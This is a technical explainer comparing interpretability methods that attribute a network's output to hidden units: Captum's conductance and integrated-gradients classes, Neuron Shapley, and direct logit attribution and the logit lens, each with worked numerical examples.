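LayerConductance returns the total conductance of each unit in the layer. Captum computes it with the step-by-step sum that Shrikumar and colleagues derived, but takes the gradient at the start of each step instead of the end. The effect of this change on the result approaches zero as the steps get smaller.

InternalInfluence returns each unit's average gradient along the same path. LayerGradientXActivation returns gradient times activation, which needs neither a baseline nor a path.

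LayerDeepLift uses DeepLIFT's Rescale rule to pass shares of the output difference back to the layer. Captum does not yet support RevealCancel, the version of DeepLIFT that did best in the digit experiment by Shrikumar and colleagues, but according to Captum's *Layer Attribution*, the rule "will be supported in later releases".

LayerIntegratedGradients records the layer's activations on the baseline input and on the actual input, then integrates the gradient along the straight line between these two sets of activations. Conductance also integrates gradients with respect to hidden units and is also complete, but its straight line runs between the inputs, so the activations may follow a curve.

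### The straight line and the curve

A network with one input shows the difference. Let $x$ go from 0 to 1, and let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(4x - 2), \qquad h_2 = x, \qquad F = \min(h_1 + h_2,\ 2).$$

The activations start at (0, 0) and end at (2, 1), and the output rises from 0 to 2.

To compute conductance, we follow the activations as $x$ increases. The unit $h_1$ stays at zero until $x = 1/2$ and then rises four times as fast as $h_2$. After that, the sum of the units is $5x - 2$, which reaches the ceiling of 2 at $x = 0.8$. The output's gradient with respect to each unit is 1 before the ceiling and 0 after it, so each unit's conductance is its activation at $x = 0.8$, which is 1.2 for $h_1$ and 0.8 for $h_2$.

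Layer Integrated Gradients raises both activations in proportion. At a fraction $t$ of the way, they are $2t$ and $t$, and their sum reaches the ceiling at $t = 2/3$. The scores are therefore 4/3 and 2/3. No input can produce the activations along this path, except at its two ends. Halfway along, for example, $h_1$ is 1 and $h_2$ is 1/2, but the only input that gives $h_2 = 1/2$ leaves $h_1$ at zero.

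The table gives the exact value of each Captum score for this network.

| Captum class | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerConductance | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| LayerIntegratedGradients | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| LayerDeepLift | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| InternalInfluence | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| LayerGradientXActivation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LayerFeatureAblation (one unit at a time) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Conductance and Layer Integrated Gradients both sum to 2, so both satisfy completeness, and the choice between them depends on what the scores are for. Conductance keeps the units' shares consistent with the shares of the inputs that feed them, and it uses only activations that some input on the path produces. Layer Integrated Gradients depends only on the two sets of activations and the layers above. Conductance seems the better choice for dividing up the output of a whole network, because impossible combinations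 of activations on the straight line can affect the Layer Integrated Gradients scores but never affect a prediction.

The ReLU bends the path here. Captum can attribute to the values entering a layer instead of those leaving it, and the values entering the ReLU layer are $4x - 2$ and $x$. (The ReLU leaves $x$ unchanged because $x$ is never negative.) These values move in a straight line as $x$ increases, so Layer Integrated Gradients now gives 1.2 and 0.8, the same scores that conductance gives on either side of the ReLU. A user of Layer Integrated Gradients can therefore change the scores by switching a seemingly minor setting.

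When the output is a linear function of the layer, each unit's score is its weight times its change in activation, whatever path the activations take. This limits what can be learned from the conductance example in the Captum paper. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained a small network to predict Boston house prices, computed the conductances of the ten neurons in its last linear layer, and observed that they were aligned with the learned weights. If those neurons feed the output directly, the weight is one of the two factors in each conductance, so some agreement would be expected.

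### Two methods called Neuron Integrated Gradients

The second confusion is over the name Neuron Integrated Gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues gave it to their method for computing total conductance, but Captum's NeuronIntegratedGradients class implements a different method. Captum's *Neuron Attribution* describes it as ordinary Integrated Gradients with the chosen neuron's activation in place of the model's output, so later layers don't affect the result.

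In this example, the network from the previous section has $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $h_2 = x_2$ and the same ceiling of 2, and both inputs go from 0 to 1. For $h_1$, Captum's NeuronIntegratedGradients gives each input a score of 1, and these add up to $h_1$'s activation of 2. The method of Shrikumar and colleagues gives $h_1$ a single score of 4/3, its share of the output. Captum's LayerConductance computes this score.

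Captum's README, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, makes the mix-up more likely. It lists the paper by Shrikumar and colleagues as the source for both LayerConductance and NeuronIntegratedGradients, but only LayerConductance implements the paper's method. When a study reports "neuron integrated gradients", the reader has to check whether the scores belong to neurons or to inputs.

NeuronConductance splits a unit's conductance among the inputs. For $h_1$ in the same network it returns (2/3, 2/3), which adds up to the LayerConductance score of 4/3. It belongs to the neuron family because its scores have the shape of the input, but it measures what the inputs contribute to the model's output through the neuron, which doesn't fit the family's definition. The user therefore has to choose an output as well as a neuron. Unlike the other neuron methods, it can't treat several neurons as one,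 because it needs the gradient of the output with respect to an individual neuron.

The breakdown can reveal effects that cancel out in the inputs' total shares. The README applies several methods to a toy network with three inputs and three hidden neurons. On one example, Integrated Gradients gives the first input a share of exactly 0, but NeuronConductance shows that this input raises the output by about 1.34 through the second neuron. The first neuron is off, so the input must have an almost equal negative effect through the third.

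### What Captum made standard

All the methods take similar arguments, so a user can switch between them and compare the results. Captum also splits long computations into smaller batches, which matters for Integrated Gradients and conductance because each step along the path adds another copy of the input. Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients with 2,990 steps on one image in VGG19, a large image classifier. The computation took 42 seconds on one GPU and 15 on eight.

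For complete methods, Captum can optionally report a convergence delta, the difference between the sum of the attributions and the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended this check. In the README's toy network, the delta is less than a millionth for Integrated Gradients and 0.063 for LayerConductance, an error of 2% on a total of about −3.15.

The delta checks only the sum of the attributions, so both (1.2, 0.8) and (4/3, 2/3) would pass in the curved-path example. The delta can also be large when the integral is accurate. For an MLP layer in a transformer, LayerConductance's delta includes the part of the change in output that bypasses the layer through the residual stream, and using more integration steps will not remove it.

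Captum includes a stricter test called infidelity, which measures how well the attributions predict the effect of changing the input. For an attribution $\Phi$ and a random perturbation $I$, it is

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi - (F(x) - F(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the change the attributions predict, and the second is the actual change. In this form, $\Phi$ contains sensitivities, like gradients. For methods that already multiply by the distance from the baseline, $I$ instead marks which features return to their baseline values, and the predicted change is the sum of those features' scores. Infidelity then resembles Sensitivity-$n$, but uses squared error instead of correlation.

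Kokhlikyan and colleagues computed infidelity for Integrated Gradients on six short film reviews and got 0.00 every time. This is weak evidence for the attributions because the perturbations came from a normal distribution with a spread parameter of only 0.03, and the predicted and actual effects of such small changes can both be close to zero. The result provides little information about the effect of deleting a word. The infidelity formula also perturbs inputs, so to test scores for hidden units, a user has to treat the layer as the input to the rest of the network. LayerFeatureAblation is a more direct check because it can reset any group of units together and measure the change in output.

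### What Captum leaves to the user

Kokhlikyan and colleagues write that the user must choose the baseline carefully, but Captum doesn't require one and uses zero by default. For an image, a zero baseline is usually black or, if the user has rescaled the pixel values to average zero, closer to grey.

The default baseline of zero is also applied to the input in LayerConductance but to the layer's activations in LayerFeatureAblation. A hidden unit may still be active on a zero input because of its bias. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 on a zero input and 3 on the actual input. With the default settings, conductance accounts for the change from 1 to 3, while ablation changes the activation from 3 to 0. Comparing the two results would then mix a difference between methods with a difference between baselines. To avoid this, the user can record the layer's activations on the baseline input and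 pass them to LayerFeatureAblation as its baseline.

The user also chooses the layer. LayerIntegratedGradients accepts several layers at once, but only if none of them feeds into another. The number of steps defaults to 50, which can be too few for a strongly nonlinear model.

Captum users have to decide what counts as a unit. In the documentation's example, LayerConductance returns 1,024 scores for each filter, one per position. To rank whole filters, as Dhamdhere and colleagues did, the user has to add these scores. Adding the signed scores preserves completeness, but adding their absolute values does not, and it can move a filter to the top of the list even if its positive and negative scores cancel.

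### Language models

*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the tools for language models that Captum 0.7.0 introduced. These tools handle prompts that are text instead of lists of numbers, and outputs that are sequences of tokens instead of single values. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* documents one wrapper for methods that perturb the prompt and another for methods that use gradients. Both wrappers can score parts of the prompt by how much they contribute to the log-probability of each generated token and of the whole response.

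An example in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, a copy of the release notes, shows how a user can define the parts of a prompt and their baselines. The prompt describes Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, Florida, and asks the model to continue with his personal interests. The baseline describes Sarah, a doctor from Seattle. Captum swaps the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun between the two versions and measures how the probability of the response changes. Each replacement is the same kind of detail as the original, so the prompt remains a normal sentence, which it wouldn't with a blank baseline. The scores attribute the response to the differences between the two descriptions.

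Version 0.8.0, released in 2025, added caching to avoid repeating parts of the computation. It also extended the gradient wrapper to LayerGradientXActivation and LayerGradientShap, which averages gradients at random points between noisy inputs and a set of baselines. The word "layer" is misleading again, because the wrapper uses these methods to score the prompt. Tokens enter the model as integer IDs, which have no useful gradient, so gradient methods have to start from the embedding layer. The release notes do not list LayerConductance among the wrapper's methods.

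To score the hidden units of a language model, a researcher has to use Captum's general layer classes. With LayerConductance, the input has to be embeddings rather than token IDs, because the method moves the input gradually from a baseline, and a number halfway between two token IDs represents an unrelated token or none. The 2026 documentation still lists Shapley value sampling only for inputs, with no layer version that would average a unit's effect over the orders in which units can be added.

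## Neuron Shapley, a unit's average effect across subnetworks

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, compute this kind of average for the units of an image network. They switch off many combinations of units, measure how much each unit improves the network when it is switched back on, and average the improvements, which requires no gradients. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's payoff among the players. In a network, the players are hidden units, usually convolutional filters, and the payoff can be any number that a test of the network produces, such as its accuracy on all images or its recall for zebras.

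### Every order of joining

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ units, and let $V(S)$ be the payoff when only the units in $S$ work normally. Ghorbani and Zou switch a filter off by fixing its output at its mean over a set of validation images, and they don't retrain the network afterwards. The Neuron Shapley value of unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}} .$$

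The numerator is the unit's marginal contribution, the improvement from adding it to the subnetwork $S$. The binomial coefficient counts the subnetworks of that size, so the formula averages within each size and then across sizes. Adding the units one at a time and averaging the unit's marginal contribution over all $n!$ orders gives the same value.

Suppose the two-unit network $F = \min(h_1 + h_2,\ 2)$ has activations $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$ on a single input. The payoff is the network's output on that input, and a missing unit has activation 0. The units can be added in two orders.

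| Order of joining | Credit to $h_1$ | Credit to $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$, then $h_2$ | 2 | 0 |
| $h_2$, then $h_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Conductance gave 4/3 and 2/3 when both activations grew in proportion, and different shares when the lower layers made them grow unevenly. The Shapley shares stay at 1.5 and 0.5 in all these cases because they depend only on the output with each unit fully on or fully off.

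In every order, the credits add up to the payoff of the full network minus the payoff of the empty one, so the averages do too:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = V(N) - V(\emptyset).$$

Ghorbani and Zou write the total as $V(N)$, which is correct only if a network with every filter switched off scores zero. This is nearly true for a classifier with 1,000 categories, but with two categories, the switched-off network can still be right about half the time by always giving the same answer.

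### What the axioms settle

The Shapley value is the only division of this total that satisfies these three axioms. A unit that never changes the payoff, whichever other units are present, gets zero. Two units that make the same difference to every subnetwork get equal values. If the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each unit's value is the sum of its values for the two.

The proof of uniqueness writes any payoff as a sum of simple ones, each equal to a fixed amount when every unit in a particular group is present and zero otherwise. The first two axioms require the group's members to share that amount equally, and additivity lets us add up each unit's shares. In the two-unit network, the amounts are 2 for $h_1$ alone, 1 for $h_2$ alone, and −1 for the pair, because together the units produce 2 instead of 3. Splitting the −1 equally gives $h_1$ a value of $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ and $h_2$ a value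 of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

Additivity is the axiom most open to doubt. Without it, a method could give an equal share to every unit that has any effect, which would be (1, 1) here. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. The paper criticizes Shapley values for inputs, where adding two games often means little. Additivity makes more sense for accuracy, because accuracy on a test set is an average of the results on single images. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of hospitals that can't share patient data but can each compute a unit's value on their own patients, for someone else to combine. This is a good reason to want additivity, but it doesn't explain why units that interact should get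 equal parts of the interaction.

### Estimating the values of 17,216 filters

An exact calculation requires the payoff of all $2^n$ subnetworks. Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier in the main experiments, has 17,216 filters before its output layer, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling:

1. They put the filters in a random order and remove them from the full network one by one. The drop in accuracy at each removal is one sample of that filter's marginal contribution.
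2. When accuracy falls below a threshold, they stop removing filters and count the contributions of the remaining ones in that order as zero.
3. They repeat this with new orders and keep a confidence interval for each filter's average. They take further samples only for filters whose interval still contains the current 100th-largest value, and finish when no such filter is left.

The last step adapts multi-armed bandit algorithms, which concentrate samples where the ranking is still uncertain. It separates the top 100 filters from the rest without measuring every value precisely. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, it needed 8.7% as many samples as plain random sampling, and the two methods' values had a rank correlation of 0.988.

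Early truncation cuts computation by about another factor of ten, because removing around 10% of Inception's filters at random is enough to break the network. It also makes the estimates incomplete. The accuracy drops recorded in one removal order add up to the full accuracy minus the accuracy at the cutoff, so the accuracy remaining at that point is not credited to any filter. One appendix to the paper gives Inception's cutoff as 20% accuracy, and another gives it as 10%.

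### Removing the highest-scoring filters

Switching off the ten filters with the highest values lowered Inception's accuracy on held-out images from 74% to 38%, and switching off twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. The network therefore can't work without a very small set of filters, but those filters don't necessarily produce most of its accuracy by themselves. The others also matter in larger numbers, since removing a random 10% of the filters breaks the network too.

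The payoff can also be recall for a single class. Ghorbani and Zou tested this for carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells. For each class, they set aside the filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, then removed 40 others with high values for that class. This severely damaged recognition of the class but left overall accuracy intact. One filter for dumbbells responded to dumbbell shapes and another to people with visible arms, presumably because photographs of dumbbells often include someone lifting them.

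Negative Shapley values can identify filters to remove when repairing a model. Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet to classify the gender of celebrity faces, then used its accuracy on a dataset balanced by gender and race as the payoff. Switching off the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy for Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the celebrity faces fell only slightly. They chose the filters using half of the balanced dataset and tested on the other half, so the gain isn't just overfitting to the images used for scoring, though both halves come from the same collection.

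They also switched off the 16 filters that most helped an adversarial attack, which changes images slightly so that the network misclassifies them. The attack then almost never succeeded, but they warn that the network is still vulnerable to a new attack designed for the modified version.

### The contest with conductance

Ghorbani and Zou compared their method with conductance. Removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values reduced Inception's accuracy to chance, while doing so with filters ranked by conductance took about twice as many removals. In the gender classifier, removing 105 filters chosen by conductance raised average accuracy to 88.7%, but Neuron Shapley achieved higher accuracy with far fewer removals. For the carousel class, recall fell to 64% after 10 removals and 40% after 20 with conductance, compared with 20% and 8% with Neuron Shapley. The gap is large, although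 there were only 25 test images, so 8% recall is two images.

These results show that Neuron Shapley is the better guide to which filters to remove. They are weaker evidence about which method divides credit better, because Neuron Shapley and the test both measure how accuracy falls when filters are missing, while conductance divides the output of an intact network on single images. In the main comparison, conductance scores were also averaged over just 100 images, whereas Neuron Shapley drew its batches from 25,000.

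Neuron Shapley and conductance take about the same time only in the implementation Ghorbani and Zou used, which computed each filter's conductance separately. On a cluster of 100 machines, Neuron Shapley took 21 hours and conductance took 19. With the simpler formula from Shrikumar and colleagues, conductance would take about 5,000 forward and backward passes for 100 images and 50 steps, while Neuron Shapley takes millions of forward passes.

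### Subnetworks that never run

The Shapley formula gives every size of subnetwork the same total weight. Since Inception breaks once about 10% of its filters are missing, roughly nine tenths of that weight falls on networks that can barely recognise anything. Adding a filter to one of these broken networks usually changes nothing, so including them shrinks all the values without greatly affecting the ranking. A filter's value is therefore roughly a tenth of its average effect on networks that are damaged but still working.

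Even the subnetworks that still work never classify an image in normal use. Kumar and colleagues raise the same problem for inputs. Suppose a model has learned from data in which the third input is always the product of the first two. Computing Shapley values by replacing inputs independently tests the model on combinations that break this rule, where its behaviour may have nothing to do with what it learned. Slack and colleagues, whom they cite, exploited this by building models that discriminated on real data but looked fair in the explanations. In a damaged network, the later layers likewise receive combinations of activations that no image produces.

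This matters less if the goal is to delete filters, because the network will then be running damaged and its behaviour in that state is what needs measuring. But an explanation of why the intact network recognised a zebra would rely on evidence from other networks.

Even exact Shapley values can misrepresent which inputs are relevant, so more accurate sampling wouldn't help. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions for which an irrelevant input has a nonzero Shapley value and a relevant one has a value of zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes this partly to the inclusion of sets of inputs that should not count. This work uses a strict logical definition, in which an input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set that is enough to guarantee the prediction. Shapley values measure an average over subsets instead, so some disagreement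 is to be expected.

One reply is to leave out some of the orders. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to keep only orders that fit known causal relationships, for example by placing a cause before its effects. This gives up the symmetry axiom, and Kumar and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on how much the analyst already knows. For transformers, *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) uses a cruder rule and stops sampling an order once fewer than half of the attention heads remain.

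### The value that replaces a missing unit

The choice of replacement value can change both the total and how it is split between units. In the two-unit network, suppose the units' mean activations over a dataset are 1 and 0.5, and a missing unit takes its mean instead of zero. The output is 1.5 with both units missing and 2 in every other case. Whichever unit joins first gets 0.5 and the other gets nothing, so each has a value of 0.25. With zero as the replacement, $h_1$ had three times the value of $h_2$.

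Researchers disagree on what value to give a missing neuron. Ghorbani and Zou prefer the mean because it preserves the average signal that later layers receive. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, use zero. They also use a different payoff, the change in the model's loss when they add a little noise to the input, because they are looking for neurons that cause errors. Two studies that report a neuron's Shapley value can therefore be measuring different things.

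In practice, the choice of replacement may matter less than the example suggests. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) replaced the activations of sets of neurons in language models, once with zeros and once with means. The accuracy drops from the two replacements correlated at 0.80 to 0.98, depending on how the neurons were chosen and how many there were. But in two Llama models, the neurons chosen by one method appeared clearly less necessary with means than with zeros. The tests covered whole sets, and small differences between single units could still reorder a ranking.

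Merrick and Taly reply by treating the reference as part of the question, an approach Kumar and colleagues also discuss. A Shapley value then explains why the output differs from the output for a chosen reference. This removes the ambiguity if the analyst has a reason for the choice, but it's unlikely that anyone had a filter's mean output over 25,000 photographs in mind as the alternative.

### Backups and partners get the same score

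Suppose two networks each contain units A and B. In the first, the payoff is 1 if at least one of the units is present, and in the second, only if both are.

| | A alone | B alone | Both | Shapley values | Loss if only A is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |

The values are the same in both networks, although removing A has no effect on one and breaks the other. Neuron Shapley improves on removing one unit at a time, which would give both units in the first network a score of zero. But it accounts for interactions by averaging over them, so its values don't show what kind of interaction the units have.

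Redundancy also changes the values of other units. If a unit C that can replace B is added to the network that needs both A and B, A's value rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. A does the same job as before, but accounts for more of the total because B now has a substitute. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for duplicated inputs.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with three numbers. The method measures how much a unit helps in every possible context, then records the smallest gain (its unique part), the gain when it acts alone minus the smallest gain (redundancy), and the largest gain minus the gain alone (synergy). For A, this gives (0, 1, 0) where either unit is enough and (0, 0, 1) where both are needed, which distinguishes the two cases. The paper tests the method on ten attention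 heads in GPT-2 by running all 1,024 combinations. This exhaustive search is impossible for thousands of filters, and the smallest and largest gains may come from badly damaged networks that an average would play down.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower question that takes less computation to answer. The method removes a chosen group of attention heads and measures how much this increases the effect of removing each remaining head. The increase equals the sum of all the interactions between that head and the group, and measuring it takes only a few runs per head. In GPT-2 small, where some heads take over when others fail, the method ranked eight known backup heads with an AUC of 0.941 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The best score computed from the intact model reached 0.665. Unlike with a Shapley value, the analyst has to know which group to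 remove.

### Heads, experts and layers

In language models, researchers mostly compute Shapley values for units larger than neurons, partly because computing them for single neurons takes more compute. Another reason is that one neuron's effect can be too small to measure reliably. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) found that, in a reasoning model with 250,880 MLP neurons, the median effect of removing one neuron was smaller than the effect of rounding errors. Rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100. The study measured single removals from an intact model, not Shapley values, but a Shapley value is an average of similarly small differences, so it would be very hard to estimate for one neuron.

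In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 32 layers has eight parallel MLPs, called experts, and a router sends every token to two of them. Scoring the 256 experts with 1,000 random orders took almost nine days on one GPU. On a set of school maths problems that the model solved about 65% of the time, removing the 70 experts with the lowest values for arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring expert. Removing the lowest-scoring expert slightly improved accuracy, which suggests that the router sometimes picks a harmful expert.

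This last result is a problem for *SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026), which otherwise answers the objection about artificial subnetworks by scoring experts using only the combinations that the router forms on real text. The payoff of a combination is the number of times the router chooses it, and an expert scores highly if its combinations are frequent and its partners seldom appear in other combinations. Zhang reports competitive accuracy after removing 20% and 40% of the experts from three models, but notes that the scores are not exact Shapley values. The scores also measure which experts the router tends to select, and those aren't always the ones that help the model.

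For attention heads, the advantage of Shapley values over a gradient score, which takes less computation, depends on how many heads are pruned. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) used the truncated bandit estimator on multilingual transformers and beat a gradient ranking by 0.6 points on average across all levels of pruning. The lead was 12.2 points with 44% of the model left, but the gradient ranking did better once more than 80% of the heads were removed, when neither pruned model was much better than chance. Other work estimates Shapley values for whole layers. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses them to decide how heavily to prune each layer, and *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) reduces the computation by training a small network to predict the payoff of untested combinations. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still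 scores neurons, to choose which ones to preserve as a network learns new tasks.

Most of these values describe performance on a whole dataset. The payoff could instead be a single logit on a single prompt, but every new prompt would need its own round of sampling. The value also doesn't show the path by which a unit affects the output. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies what an expert contributes but not how.

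A Shapley calculation with very few players can give some information about routes, and it needs no sampling. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides an attention head's importance among its queries, keys and values. The queries and keys together determine which positions the head attends to, and the values determine what information it moves. Each of the three can come from the original prompt or from a contrasting one, so there are only eight combinations to evaluate. The three shares add up to the head's importance with all three from the original prompt minus its importance with none. They show which of the head's inputs mattered, but not what happened to its output afterwards.

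## Direct logit attribution and the logit lens

Direct logit attribution credits each attention head and each MLP in a transformer with what it adds directly to a logit. The last step from these components to the logits is almost a sum, so a single run of the model is enough to compute the split. Conductance, by contrast, requires a path from a baseline input, and Neuron Shapley requires sampling subnetworks. The split is exact, but it covers only the last step.

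### The residual stream as a sum

The residual stream is a running sum, so the final residual vector $r$ at the last token position is

$$r = e + \sum_{h} a_h + \sum_{m} o_m ,$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_h$ is the output of attention head $h$, and $o_m$ is the output of MLP $m$. The usual description of attention hides part of this sum, because it stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives the same result, so each head adds its own vector to the stream. GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 144 heads, 12 MLPs and an embedding, which makes 157 terms plus some constants.

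The unembedding matrix that turns $r$ into logits is linear, but a normalization step comes first. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, divides the result by a scale $S$, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Only the division is a problem, because $S$ is proportional to the length of the vector (after subtracting the average) and so depends on all the components together. If we hold $S$ at the value it took in this run, the logit of token $t$ is

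$$\ell_t = \frac{w_t \cdot r}{S} + b_t = \sum_i \frac{w_t \cdot C_i}{S} + b_t .$$

The sum runs over all the components $C_i$, which are the embedding, the heads and the MLPs. The vector $w_t$ is the token's unembedding vector with the fixed steps of the normalization multiplied in, and $b_t$ is a constant that belongs to no component. Each term is the component's direct effect on the logit. Since $S$ keeps its actual value, the terms and $b_t$ add up to the logit the model produced.

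We can also divide MLPs and attention heads into smaller components. An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' activations, each multiplied by that neuron's output weights, so each neuron has its own direct effect. A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so we can split its effect among the earlier words of the prompt.

### Three components and two names

Suppose a tiny model with one head, one MLP and a two-dimensional residual stream is given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The normalization only divides the residual vector by its length. The unembedding vectors are (10, 5) for "Mary" and (5, 10) for "John". The final residual vector is (4, 3), so its length is $S = 5$.

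| Component | Vector | Effect on "Mary" | Effect on "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Attention head | (3, 0) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| MLP | (1, 2) | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Sum | (4, 3) | 11 | 10 | 1 |

For example, the head's effect on "Mary" is $(3 \times 10 + 0 \times 5)/5 = 6$.

Researchers often divide the difference between two logits into contributions from each component, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A difference of 1 makes "Mary" about 2.7 times as probable as "John". The MLP adds 4 to the logit for "Mary" but 5 to the logit for "John", so it favours the wrong name. In a real model, a component that raises the logits of all names about equally would have a large effect on the logit for "Mary" but almost none on the choice between the two names.

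Freezing $S$ greatly changes the gradient. If we let $S$ vary and compute gradient times activation for the difference, the embedding, the head and the MLP get −1.12, 2.52 and −1.40. Doubling all three vectors would leave the normalized stream unchanged, so the gradient in the direction of $r$ is zero and these values add up to exactly 0. With $S$ frozen, gradient times activation gives −1, 3 and −1, the same as the direct effects.

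### The agreement of scores on a linear function

On the saturated network $F = \min(h_1 + h_2,\ 2)$, gradient times activation, conductance, Shapley values and removing one unit at a time gave four different answers. On a linear function with a zero baseline, they all give the same answer. Let

$$F(h) = b + \sum_i w_i h_i .$$

If $h_i$ is a vector, as it is for a head, then $w_i h_i$ is a dot product. The four scores for unit $i$ are as follows:

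- The gradient with respect to $h_i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, so gradient times activation is $w_i h_i$.
- Conductance is $\int_0^1 w_i \frac{dh_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$. Since $w_i$ is constant, the integral is $w_i$ times the total change in $h_i$, whatever route the activation takes. If the activation starts at zero, this is $w_i h_i$.
- Adding the unit to any subset of the others raises $F$ by $w_i h_i$. The Shapley value averages these identical numbers.
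- Setting the unit to zero while the others keep their values lowers $F$ by $w_i h_i$.

Removing several units lowers $F$ by the sum of their shares, so the scores also satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$. The frozen last step of a transformer is a linear function of this kind, so its attributions are exact in all three senses: the shares add up, need no estimation, and predict the effect of removing any set of units.

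The last of these claims holds only if $S$ and the outputs of all other components stay at their recorded values. Removing a head from the real model changes the input to later layers, which may change their outputs.

The choice of baseline can also change the shares. If each unit starts from a baseline value $h_i'$, conductance, Shapley values and ablation all give $w_i (h_i - h_i')$, while gradient times activation still gives $w_i h_i$. Direct logit attribution normally uses a baseline of zero. Conductance takes its baseline values from an input, and a transformer has no natural input on which every component's output is zero, so conductance would normally give different shares, even for this linear step.

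### Reading the stream after each layer

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens on LessWrong in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a year before Elhage and colleagues' paper. The method applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. The resulting logits show which tokens score highest at that depth. The logit lens decodes the partial sum up to a given layer, rather than each term separately as direct logit attribution does.

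The post applied the logit lens to the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The top token was often nonsense in the earliest layers. It was plausible in later layers, and often stopped changing long before the final one. After "model with 175", the top token was "million" in some intermediate layers and a comma in the final layer, whereas the abstract continues with "billion". In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top token only in the last few layers, although the model could have predicted it by copying the first.

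The post gives two reasons why intermediate vectors make sense when read in the output vocabulary. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, which tends to preserve the meaning of its directions. Training also penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. Neither reason guarantees that the method will work, because a network could rotate the stream at every layer and compute the same function, yet produce nonsense under the lens.

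Elhage and colleagues see their approach as using the same linear structure but treating the components as the basic objects, because the stream is only their sum. This is useful when the effects of heads in the same layer cancel out. If one head raises a logit and another lowers it by the same amount, the lens shows no change, while direct logit attribution shows both effects.

Subtracting one lens reading from the next does not recover even the total effect of a layer, because the lens recomputes the normalization for each partial sum. The table shows this for the difference between "Mary" and "John" in the three-component example.

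| Read after | Stream | Length | Lens reading | Change in reading | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1) | 1 | −5 | −5 | −1 |
| Attention head | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 3.16 | 8.16 | 3 |
| MLP | (4, 3) | 5 | 1 | −2.16 | −1 |

The last two columns each add up to 1, so both are complete. But the change in the reading after the head includes the effect of rescaling the embedding, which the head did not write. If we divide every partial sum by the final length of 5, the readings become −1, 2 and 1, and the changes equal the direct effects. Published lens readings normalize each partial sum separately and often show probabilities instead of logits, so they don't give an additive account of the layers.

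### When the logit lens fails

The logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the lens finds no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top token in more than half the layers is often the input token rather than a plausible next token. Nostalgebraist had already noticed the problem on GPT-Neo and tried keeping the model's last layer as part of the lens, which helped only partly.

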